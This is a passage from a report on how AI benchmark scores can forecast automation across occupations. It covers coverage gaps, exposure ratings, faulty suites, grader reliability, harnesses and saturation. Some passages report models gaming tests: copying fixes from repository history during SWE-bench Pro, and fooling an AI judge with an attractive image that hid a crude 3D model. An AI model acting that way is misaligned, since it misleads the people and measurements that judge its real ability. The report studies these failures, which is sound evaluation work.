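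The cheap suite may also not measure how hard an occupation is, because a model's score depends on how well o3-mini did on the same request. If o3-mini is poor at legal work, other models will get high scores there even if their own legal work is mediocre. GDPval has a similar problem, since its scores depend on how good the human expert's deliverable was. A line fitted between the two suites' scores therefore relates performance relative to o3-mini to performance relative to a professional.

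Wan and colleagues checked whether their suite measures anything beyond the models' general strength, which any good benchmark would pick up. In most comparisons, their occupation-level scores predicted GDPval at least as well as generic benchmarks did, and seven of the nine results were statistically significant. The occupation-specific tests therefore seem to add some information, although they rank the models similarly across kinds of work.

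*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) takes its questions from the publications of regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. It reports a rank correlation of 0.90 with GDPval across five models, and of 0.92 across eleven models with a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. These correlations also use models, rather than occupations, as data points.

ORQA's occupation-level scores are very noisy because the benchmark has 480 multiple-choice questions for 116 occupations, or about four each. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% overall, but 0% for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens. If the model had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and every occupation had four questions, about three occupations would score zero by chance. Krishnan and colleagues themselves describe results for occupations with few questions as exploratory.

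### Exposure ratings

Some researchers calculate exposure ratings from benchmark scores. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) introduced the Benchmark-based AI Occupational Exposure index (BAIOE), which links progress on language, reasoning and vision benchmarks to 52 human abilities in O*NET, and those abilities to occupations.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes a mapping in the same style. If c_a is AI's estimated capability in ability a, and w_a is the importance that O*NET gives that ability in an occupation, the occupation's score is the weighted average

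(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅₂c₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂).

A further adjustment raises the score for tasks such as data entry and lowers it for tasks that involve physical work or dealing with people.

Gulati presents the index as a way to "track and forecast" where pressure to automate will emerge. The index can track exposure because its ratings change whenever new benchmark results arrive. Forecasting exposure requires a separate forecast of benchmark scores, which the index can convert into job ratings. Suppose a law job depends 70% on writing and 30% on vision, and a design job 30% on writing and 70% on vision. With benchmark scores of 80% for writing and 30% for vision, the law job's rating is 65 and the design job's is 45. If the scores are forecast to rise to 90% and 60%, the forecast ratings are 81 and 69.

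The average also lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. A system that writes well but has poor vision may be unable to do a design job that needs both skills. A forecaster should check that the index and the suite on the vertical axis don't share benchmarks, or the line will partly plot a score against itself.

Other ratings come from language models that read descriptions of tasks. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a model rates each O*NET task from 0 to 100 on whether the best AI systems available on the date of the rating could perform it. The paper therefore describes the measure as having an "explicit vintage", meaning that it applies only to that date. If nobody updates the ratings, a line fitted to ratings and scores from 2025 will always predict the same scores. If somebody does update them, the old line is valid only if a 10-point rise in an occupation's rating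 changes its score by as much as scores differed in 2025 between occupations rated 10 points apart.

Ratings made at the same time can also differ. Wan and colleagues compared two methods across 857 occupations. One compares a task with a general list of what AI can do. In the other, a language model plays a worker, breaks the task into steps and estimates the time a chatbot would save on each. At least half the tasks offered time savings of 25% or more in 68.7% of occupations by the list method, but in only 46.6% by the step-by-step method.

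For a restaurant host who takes reservations, the list method put the time saved at 80–100%. The step-by-step method put it at 0–25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the booking system is little help. So the same occupation can be at opposite ends of the horizontal axis, depending on who made the ratings.

### Ranking occupations and filling small gaps

A line fitted across occupations is most useful for estimating what a current model can do in an occupation with little or no test data, provided similar occupations have plenty. This estimate requires no assumption about how scores change over time. If the new occupation falls within the range of those already tested, it also matters little whether the true relationship is curved.

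When an occupation has only a few tasks, a line fitted to other occupations may estimate a model's score more accurately than a direct test. Suppose the line predicts a score of 55% for paralegals, with a typical error of 10 points, and the model completes four of five paralegal tasks, for a score of 80%. The direct score has a standard error of about 22 points. The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one divided by its squared error. This gives the line 83% of the weight and produces an estimate of 59%. If the model had completed 24 of 30 tasks, the direct score would get more than half the weight and the estimate would be 69%.

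The forecaster can check the 10-point error by leaving out each tested occupation in turn and predicting its score from the rest. With 30 tasks per occupation, a typical miss would be about 13 or 14 points rather than 10, because the measured scores are noisy too.

Scores can rank occupations only roughly. With 30 tasks each, two occupations that score near 50% must differ by about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Thirty tasks are enough to separate occupations where a model does well from those where it does badly, but the middle of a ranking from 1 to 44 would be mostly noise.

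To predict next year's score for paralegals, the forecaster could start from the 59% and add the expected gain from a trend across successive models. If the average occupation is likely to gain one unit of log-odds, and the paralegal score improves at the average rate, it would reach 80%. If it instead outpaced the average by as much as economics did on BusinessCaseBench, it would reach 88%.

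## What can be inferred about work that no suite tests

A line fitted across occupations can estimate a missing score for paralegals because suites already test lawyers and other office workers. Most work does not closely resemble anything that suites test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that existing suites test little or not at all.

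### Mercor's benchmark map

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, chose 29 suites and had a language model tag each prompt with every O*NET task it seemed to represent. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts carry its tag. The suites cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%. They cover at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations, or 23%, and none in six of the 22 job families. Even the 208 occupations are mostly untested, since they average 4.4 covered tasks each and a typical O*NET occupation lists about 20.

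Mercor converted tasks into hours using figures from *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). O*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge which task takes longer in every pair within an occupation. They then looked for durations that fit the resulting ranking and add up to seven hours a day when multiplied by the task frequencies.

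The share of a job's tasks that language models could speed up can differ greatly from the share of working time those tasks take. According to an older rating that gives minor tasks half weight, language models could speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's time. For actuaries, they could speed up 37% of tasks, which take up 89% of the time.

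These estimates are rough. When 52 workers in five occupations ranked their own tasks by duration, the group rankings agreed moderately with the estimated ones (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.50 and 0.66). Individual workers agreed with their group about as closely as the estimates did. This comparison checks only the order of the durations, not the number of hours. In 64% of occupations, the researchers also had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution.

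Mercor calls its results provisional, and most of the limits it lists make coverage look too low. Mercor chose the 29 suites, and any suite it left out could add covered tasks. It capped the number of suites per job family, which lowers the figures for heavily tested fields such as software engineering. It also excluded saturated suites, and so probably some of the work that AI does best. It included only agentic suites, in which a system has to carry out the work instead of answering questions about it. Mertens and colleagues had workers grade text assignments drawn from 6,648 O*NET tasks, seven times as many as Mercor counts as covered. But most of those tasks would fail the five-prompt rule, because they had fewer than two assignments each on average.

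The five-prompt rule can also make coverage look too high. O*NET lists preparing and reviewing wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts as a single task for lawyers, so five prompts about leases would be enough for the whole task to count as covered.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells evaluations and training data to AI labs and other companies, so a map showing that most work is untested is good advertising for it. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and predicted that every job will need its own AI agents.

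University researchers had already found a similar imbalance, using the tagging method that Mercor later adapted. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 suites containing 72,342 tasks. Most of the tasks fell into computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% and 70% of the work in those fields is digital. Wang and colleagues put the suites' combined coverage of work domains at 56.5%, far above Mercor's 5%, but they apparently counted job families, of which the suites reached 13 out of 23. Their study is independent evidence that testing is lopsided, though only Mercor reports the 90% figure.

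### What follows without further assumptions

Suppose that suites cover a tenth of all working hours and that the best system completes 70% of the covered work, weighted by hours. Its success rate on the other nine-tenths could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall success rate is at least

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 0% = 7%

and at most

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 100% = 97%.

If c is the covered share of hours and s is the score on it, the overall rate lies between cs and cs + (1 − c). The width of this range is 1 − c, whatever the score. With 10% coverage, raising the score from 70% to 90% moves the range from 7–97% to 9–99%, which is still 90 points wide. If Mercor had missed half of the covered hours, coverage would be 20% and a 70% score would give a range of 14–94%, so the omission would make little difference.

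Even a correct forecast of a suite's score doesn't determine how much the overall success rate will rise. If a suite covers 10% of the work, and a forecaster correctly predicts that its score will rise from 70% to 90% next year, the overall rate must rise by at least two percentage points, provided the system gets no worse at anything else. Any further rise depends on the untested work.

Facts about the system can narrow the range. For example, a system that can only produce files can't repair a roof or lift a patient. If such physical work made up 40% of all hours and none of it was tested, the upper limit would drop from 97% to 57%. The lower limit would stay at 7%, because this fact doesn't show that the system can do any of the other untested work.

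### Untested work as a random omission

If the covered tasks were a random sample of all work, the system's overall success rate would also be about 70%. But a random sample would cover similar shares of every job family. On Mercor's map, suites cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor also fitted a regression across tasks and found that a task is more likely to be covered if it was rated in the past as one AI could speed up, and if its occupation has a large wage bill (the average wage times the number of workers). Suites cover many of lawyers' tasks but almost none of the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though their AI ratings are similar. The regression doesn't show that high pay matters by itself, because an occupation can also have a large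 wage bill by employing many people.

Mercor concludes that AI developers and researchers are concentrating on the largest labor markets first. But Mercor picked the suites partly for their economic relevance, which may explain some of this pattern. Wang and colleagues, whose list had no cap on software suites, concluded that convenience influences what gets benchmarked more than employment or economic value does. Benchmark builders favor work with instructions that are easy to write down and results that are easy to check.

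The same preference affects which tasks they choose within an occupation. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI and economics, contrasts GDPval's detailed, self-contained requests with the vaguer briefs of the Remote Labor Index. Yet even the Remote Labor Index projects were selected for tidiness. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its builders started with 550 projects and kept 240 after checking them for completeness, reproducibility and professional quality. Projects with incomplete files are unsuitable for a benchmark, but they are common in ordinary work.

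These choices bias the score in both directions. Self-contained work that AI developers can easily check is probably easier for AI than other work, so favoring it in the tests makes 70% too high an estimate for untested work. Leaving out saturated suites lowers the score because it removes work that AI does well. Nobody knows which effect is larger for desk work. For the economy as a whole, 70% is almost certainly too high because so much of the untested work is physical.

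### Reweighting by observed traits

A forecaster can correct for some of this by sorting work into groups and weighting each group properly. Suppose an exposure rating divides all work into two groups.

| Exposure rating | Score on tested work | Share of tested hours | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 90% | 40% |
| Low | 25% | 10% | 60% |

The average score on the tested work is 70%, but it falls to 45% when each kind of work is weighted by its share of all hours. Pollsters reweight their samples in the same way when too many of their respondents are old or college-educated.

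Reweighting requires some tested work in every group, which rules out grouping by job family, since six families have no tested work. It also assumes that within each group the untested work is as hard for AI as the tested work. That is plausible only if the rating captures most of what makes work hard for AI.

The most widely used rating comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), a paper led by a team at OpenAI. GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Mercor used this rating in its regression.

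In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) compared the rating with Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. They used the AUC to measure how well the rating separates used tasks from unused ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen used task has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unused one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

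Among the 1,863 test tasks rated feasible (0.5 or 1), the rating's AUC was only 0.543. Because these tasks have just two possible ratings, that AUC implies that used tasks were rated 1 only about nine percentage points more often than unused ones.

The AUC on all 3,391 test tasks was higher, at 0.766, but that figure is circular. Anthropic's measure counts a task as used only if its old rating is feasible, so each of the 257 used tasks automatically ranks above all 1,528 tasks rated infeasible. These automatic rankings account for the entire rise from 0.543 to 0.766.

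Mouchel and colleagues also had seven open-weight models rate every task again, using a rubric updated for current AI systems. Combining these ratings in different ways gave AUCs of 0.642 to 0.670 on the feasible tasks. This improves on the old rating, and most of the improvement remained when they rounded the new ratings to the same three values. The best version still ranks an unused task above a used one about a third of the time.

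Usage doesn't measure success, however. People may do a task with another company's product, or use Claude for a small part of a task it could never complete. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports from its own polling that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. The low AUC therefore doesn't prove that exposure ratings fail to predict scores. A better test would be to hide the scores of some covered tasks, predict them from the ratings and the remaining scores, and compare the predictions with the hidden scores. When Patel and colleagues ran a similar test with business disciplines, knowing an unseen case's discipline didn't help.

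The half credit for tasks that need additional software also has a large effect. Mouchel and colleagues calculate that the number of US workers in occupations rated above 0.5 would be 5.5 million if such tasks got no credit and 74.1 million if they got full credit. No test can settle how much credit is right, because it depends on how far to count software that doesn't exist yet. In the table above, with the same scores in each group, the reweighted estimate would be 35% if the high-exposure group had 20% of all hours instead of 40%, and 55% if it had 60%.

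### Modeling how tasks enter a suite

Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody has recorded. Two contracts may belong to the same O*NET task and have the same exposure rating even though only one client explained in writing what he wanted. The contract with written instructions is more likely to end up in a suite, and an AI system is more likely to draft it well.

A statistical model of selection is meant to estimate this hidden link between being tested and being easy for AI. This requires a variable that affects whether work gets into a suite but has no other connection to how well AI does it. An occupation's wage bill is a promising candidate. If suites include lawyers' drafting and leave out court clerks' drafting only because law firms are a bigger market, AI's scores on the lawyers' work should be a fair guide to how well it would do similar drafting for clerks.

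But a large wage bill probably improves AI performance too. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks shape the tasks on which developers train agents. Foody says that the usual sequence is to build public evaluations and then train models, and that AI labs want models that do economically valuable work. Developers therefore have reason to train more on lawyers' tasks than on court clerks'. If they do, an estimate that leaves out the wage bill's effect on performance will overstate how well AI does the clerks' work.

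A forecaster can instead assume a limit on how different the untested work is, and see how the answer changes with that limit. A score of 70% means odds of success of 7 to 3. If the odds on untested work are a third as high, its success rate is 44% and the overall rate is 46%. If they are three times as high, the overall rate is 86%. So a forecaster who is confident that the odds differ by at most a factor of three can narrow the range from 7–97% to 46–86%. With a factor of ten, the range is 24–93%. Scores on the tested work can't show which factor is right.

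Testing a sample of the untested work would help more than a better correction. Suppose researchers drew 100 untested tasks at random, with each task's chance proportional to the hours people spend on it, and had practitioners write one assignment for each. If a system completed 50 of them, its estimated success rate on untested work would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The overall rate would then be 52%, give or take 9 points. Some tasks, such as supervising a team for a year, can't practically be tested. If 20 of the 100 were like that, their unknown results would widen the range by 18 points, but it would still be less than half as wide as the original 90 points.

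### Jobs as lists of tasks

All of these calculations treat work as a list of tasks whose hours add up. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, object that jobs don't break down that way, because a list leaves out knowledge that workers can't put into words, relationships with clients and colleagues, and the way one task leads to the next. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the task list misrepresents how people work.

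As evidence that a job is more than its tasks, Lund and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which three recent models applied the 2023 rubric. The models' average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and the ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues argue that judgment and relationships matter most in these jobs. But the ratings may also differ because the rubric is vague about mixed tasks, which a more careful rubric could fix, so the disagreement is at best indirect evidence for their claim.

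Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend the task-based approach by arguing that a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. It makes particular activities cheaper or faster, and the effect on the job is the sum of those changes. They cite Autor and colleagues, who found that the American shift away from routine work between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly within occupations, so looking only at job titles would have missed most of it. Autor and Thompson later used changes in the expertise that an occupation's tasks require to predict changes in its wages and employment.

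This is a good reply to the claim that task lists are useless. But the historical studies explain how jobs changed while people still did them, and those people supplied whatever the lists left out. These omissions matter much more when the question is whether AI can do a whole job. Mercor's *AI impact on jobs* likewise cautions that a strong score shows that a model completed a task, not that a professional role is being replaced.

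The hours estimates can't measure unlisted work either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that listed tasks fill seven hours of an eight-hour day in every occupation, leaving one hour for breaks, unlisted work and the like. They make the same assumption whether the unlisted work is trivial or essential to the job.

The connections between tasks also affect how much labor AI saves. Windfall Trust summarizes a theory by the economist Philip Trammell, in which automation has a large effect only once AI can do most of the tasks in a sequence. Suppose a 40-hour project has five eight-hour tasks, and AI can do four of them. If a person has to spend two hours explaining and checking each of the four, the project still takes 16 hours of human work, a saving of 60% rather than 80%. If AI then learns to do the fifth task and nobody has to explain or check anything, the remaining 16 hours disappear,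 which is 40% of the original hours even though the fifth task was only 20% of the project.

Researchers could measure how much the connections between tasks matter by testing one system on whole projects and, separately, on the tasks within them. If each project consists of three tasks and the system completes each task 90% of the time, it should complete about 73% of the projects, assuming failures are independent. If it completes only 40%, the 33-point gap is due to something the separate tests left out, such as the need to notice that the second task has made the first one's result obsolete.

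## Where scores stop rising, and how ceilings and floors mislead

A suite's score can stop rising while AI systems keep improving at the work it represents. Some tasks are impossible to pass because the answer key is wrong, or because the tests check for something the instructions don't mention. A forecaster who assumes 100% is attainable may mistake faults in the suite for a slowdown in AI.

### Audits of coding and mathematics suites

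SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The system is given the code and a description of the problem, and it succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. The projects' programmers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix may fail even if it works.

By February 2026 progress on the suite had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not specify, such as the name of a new function. In 26, the tests checked for features that the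 description did not mention. One description, for example, covered only one of the three bugs fixed by the original repair, but the tests covered all three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI reviewed, which were ones that o3 often failed. If the same rate applied to all 500, about 297 would be faulty, and no system could have scored much above 41% without luck or inside knowledge. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the suite is faulty. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. Few of the 362 unreviewed problems can have tests that reject correct repairs, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests that accept bad ones.

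A lower ceiling changes what the slowdown means. For a suite with ceiling c, the equivalent of log-odds is

ln(p / (c − p)).

Going from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25, more than three times as much, if the ceiling is 83.6%. The true gain could be anywhere in between, because 83.6% isn't a hard limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all of them were among the 82, the effective ceiling for such a model was at least 89.8%, and the gain is about 0.59 or less.

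OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder suite of the same type, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that suite too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, says an automated filter screened the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the suite. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30%. These percentages are shares of the whole suite, although the filter may have missed some faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports an independent audit of every task that found 15–24% of them unsolvable.

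Yet the best score on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, well past the 70% one might expect as the limit. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy, with tests that check so little that incomplete repairs pass. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the suite and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding those tasks from the broken count leaves about 23% of the suite unsolvable by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. That puts the ceiling at 75–77%, so a score of 80.3% is still suspiciously high.

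Epoch AI found even more errors in its mathematics suite, FrontierMath. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together, these make up 42% of the original 350 problems and include 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. Because Epoch AI reviewed every problem, the 42% is an error rate for the whole suite, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%.

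A system that solved a FrontierMath problem correctly would have received no credit if the answer key was wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company's blog post, reports that correcting the benchmark raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly intact. The old and new scores don't belong on one trend line, because a forecaster would then count the gains from the corrections as progress in AI.

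### Answers the systems had already seen

Contamination, which means that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers, can help a model pass tests with unstated requirements. For example, while working on a problem in Django, a popular web framework, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem description did not specify it.

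OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID number. OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and they don't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

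Systems can also look up answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a test by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, in which 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

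If those figures are right, Opus retrieved the answers to about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve them. It must have been able to solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself. The restrictions may also have blocked documentation that any programmer would consult, in which case copying added less than 14 points. The restricted score of 73.0% is just below the 75–77% ceiling that the audit implies, so this suite may have little room left to measure improvement.

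### Graders who disagree

When people judge the work, the ceiling depends on how reliable they are. Suppose a grader picks the better of two deliverables with probability q, mistakes are independent, and there are no ties. Two graders then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, which corresponds to a probability q of about 0.82 that a grader picks the better work. A system that did better work than the expert on every task would win only 82% of its comparisons. If the majority of three graders decided each comparison, it would win 92%.

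This probably overstates how often graders err in lopsided comparisons. If they always erred 18% of the time, even a system whose work was always worse would win 18% of its comparisons, and GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Mistakes must be rarer when one deliverable is much better, so the ceiling for a far superior system should be above 82%. But some disagreement is a matter of taste rather than error. Two editors may want different things from the same article, and adding more graders wouldn't make it satisfy both.

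### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose the top score on a new suite rises from 2.5% to 5% to 10% at three equally spaced dates. The table shows two S-curves fitted to those scores, with ceilings of 100% and 60%.

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 | 49.9% | 39.7% |
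| 7 | 67.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 | 81.2% | 54.0% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 57.0% |

The two curves in the table differ by at most 0.1 points over the first three dates and by 33 points six steps later. On a suite of 240 tasks, a score of 10% has a standard error of about two points, so the first three scores can't distinguish the curves. Even a curve with a ceiling of 20% comes within about 0.3 points of all three scores. The gap becomes obvious only at the sixth date, after the lower curve has passed half of its ceiling.

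Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the relative growth rate at score y is

k × (1 − y/L),

where k is the initial growth rate. At a score of 10%, the factor in brackets is 0.90 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.83 if it is 60%. A slightly higher k almost cancels the difference. Early scores therefore reveal a lot about k and very little about L. The logistic shape is itself an assumption, and other S-curves are worse. If growth doesn't begin to slow until the score is halfway to the ceiling, even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from the first half contain no information about where the ceiling is.

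Software will fit a ceiling anyway. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level (20% in the example), and that the true limit is often much higher. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. That is sensible for sales of a new product, but the highest possible ceiling for a benchmark is always 100%, and audits show that this can be far too high.

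Independent evidence about the tasks is a better guide. If reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen tasks and found 16 impossible to pass, the ceiling would be about 84%, give or take four points, whatever the current score. Once systems solve most of a suite, reviewers can save work by checking only the tasks that strong systems keep failing, because most faults that reject good work will be in those tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took this approach, which made it a good way to estimate the suite's ceiling, though a poor way to estimate its error rate. When the top score is still 10%, systems keep failing nearly every task, so this approach saves almost no work.

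Knowing how fast scores should grow also helps in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated 500 sets of five noisy measurements, all from before the midpoint of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. For a new suite, a forecaster might take the growth rate from similar suites that have passed their midpoints. Individual estimates still varied by nearly a fifth of the true value, so knowing the growth rate doesn't replace checking the tasks.

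### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same private games.

The difference comes from the harness. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the suite, uses a Standard harness that treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra's run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

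The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning turned off, but only 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Across effort settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Someone who saw only the adapter results might conclude that extra reasoning hardly helps, but those scores were already too close to 100% to rise much.

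A forecaster can't convert scores between the two harnesses by adding a fixed amount. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, where preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.40 in log-odds. The same gain would raise Astra's score from 62.7% to 87%, but Astra scored 98.6% at the same effort setting.

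Much of the news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web points out this mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. In log-odds, the gap between those two scores is 9.4, but the gap between the models' Standard scores is only 3.0, so mixing harnesses triples the apparent progress.

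OpenAI has an interest in the harness that gives its models higher scores. But its argument that customers use its models with these features is good, and a forecast of what the product can do should include them. The Standard harness is better for measuring a trend across companies because it changes less from model to model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

### Judges that newer models fool

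A change of judge can have the same effect as a change of harness. The Center for AI Safety tuned its AI judge for the Remote Labor Index to match human verdicts on earlier systems, but the judge overstated the pass rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. The error grew as the systems improved, which makes it harder to correct than a constant error. From the earlier systems to the newer pair, the average pass rate rose about sixfold in the AI judge's grading and little more than twofold in human grading. An AI judge can therefore exaggerate a trend even if someone checked it carefully at the start.

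The Center explains that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. One project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which current AI agents do badly. GDPval's automated grader performs better, but the Center notes that it agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

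### Ties at the top and at the bottom

Systems tie when a suite is nearly solved, and also when it is so hard that they all fail. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a suite stagnated, rather than saturated, if its top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not yet close to the ceiling. Forecasters need to tell the two apart because scores on a stagnated suite may soon rise quickly, while those on a saturated suite have little room left to rise.

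To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. If the result is R, their index is

exp(−R²),

which is 1 when the five systems tie exactly and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation.

That count is only a rough guide. The index contains no separate estimate of the ceiling, so five systems that all score 3% would get as high a value as five that all score 97%. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n questions. If the best and fifth-best systems score 93% and 89% on 500 questions, the index is 0.80. With the usual standard error, it would be below 0.01, in their lowest category. When they tried the usual formula, the order of the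 benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

Large improvements near the floor are easy to overlook on a chart of percentages. On ARC-AGI-3's official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The first gain was 7 percentage points and the second was 55, but in log-odds both were 3.0. The comparison is rough, because the score measures efficiency as well as success.

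### Saturation of a suite and mastery of a field

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but only 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. Astra solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

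No human had solved these problems, so the 3% doesn't show that Astra is worse at mathematics than people. It does show that plenty of mathematics was left to measure after the older suite was saturated. FrontierMath's problems have known answers that a program can check, and finding such answers is only part of what mathematicians do. Progress on the new set may be quick. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, though that count includes solutions found without AI.

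ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's near-perfect score amounts to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. If a suite's tasks are sound and the system hasn't seen the answers, saturating the suite is good evidence that the system can do that kind of task.

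### When old suites drop out of an average

Organizations that publish an average over many suites usually replace the saturated ones. Suppose the best system scores 95%, 90%, 60% and 35% on an index's four suites, for an average of 70%. The publisher then replaces the first two with new suites on which the same system scores 15% and 20%. The average falls to 32.5%, although no system has become worse. If the publisher does this every year or two, the average can stay near the middle of the scale indefinitely, even while the systems improve greatly.

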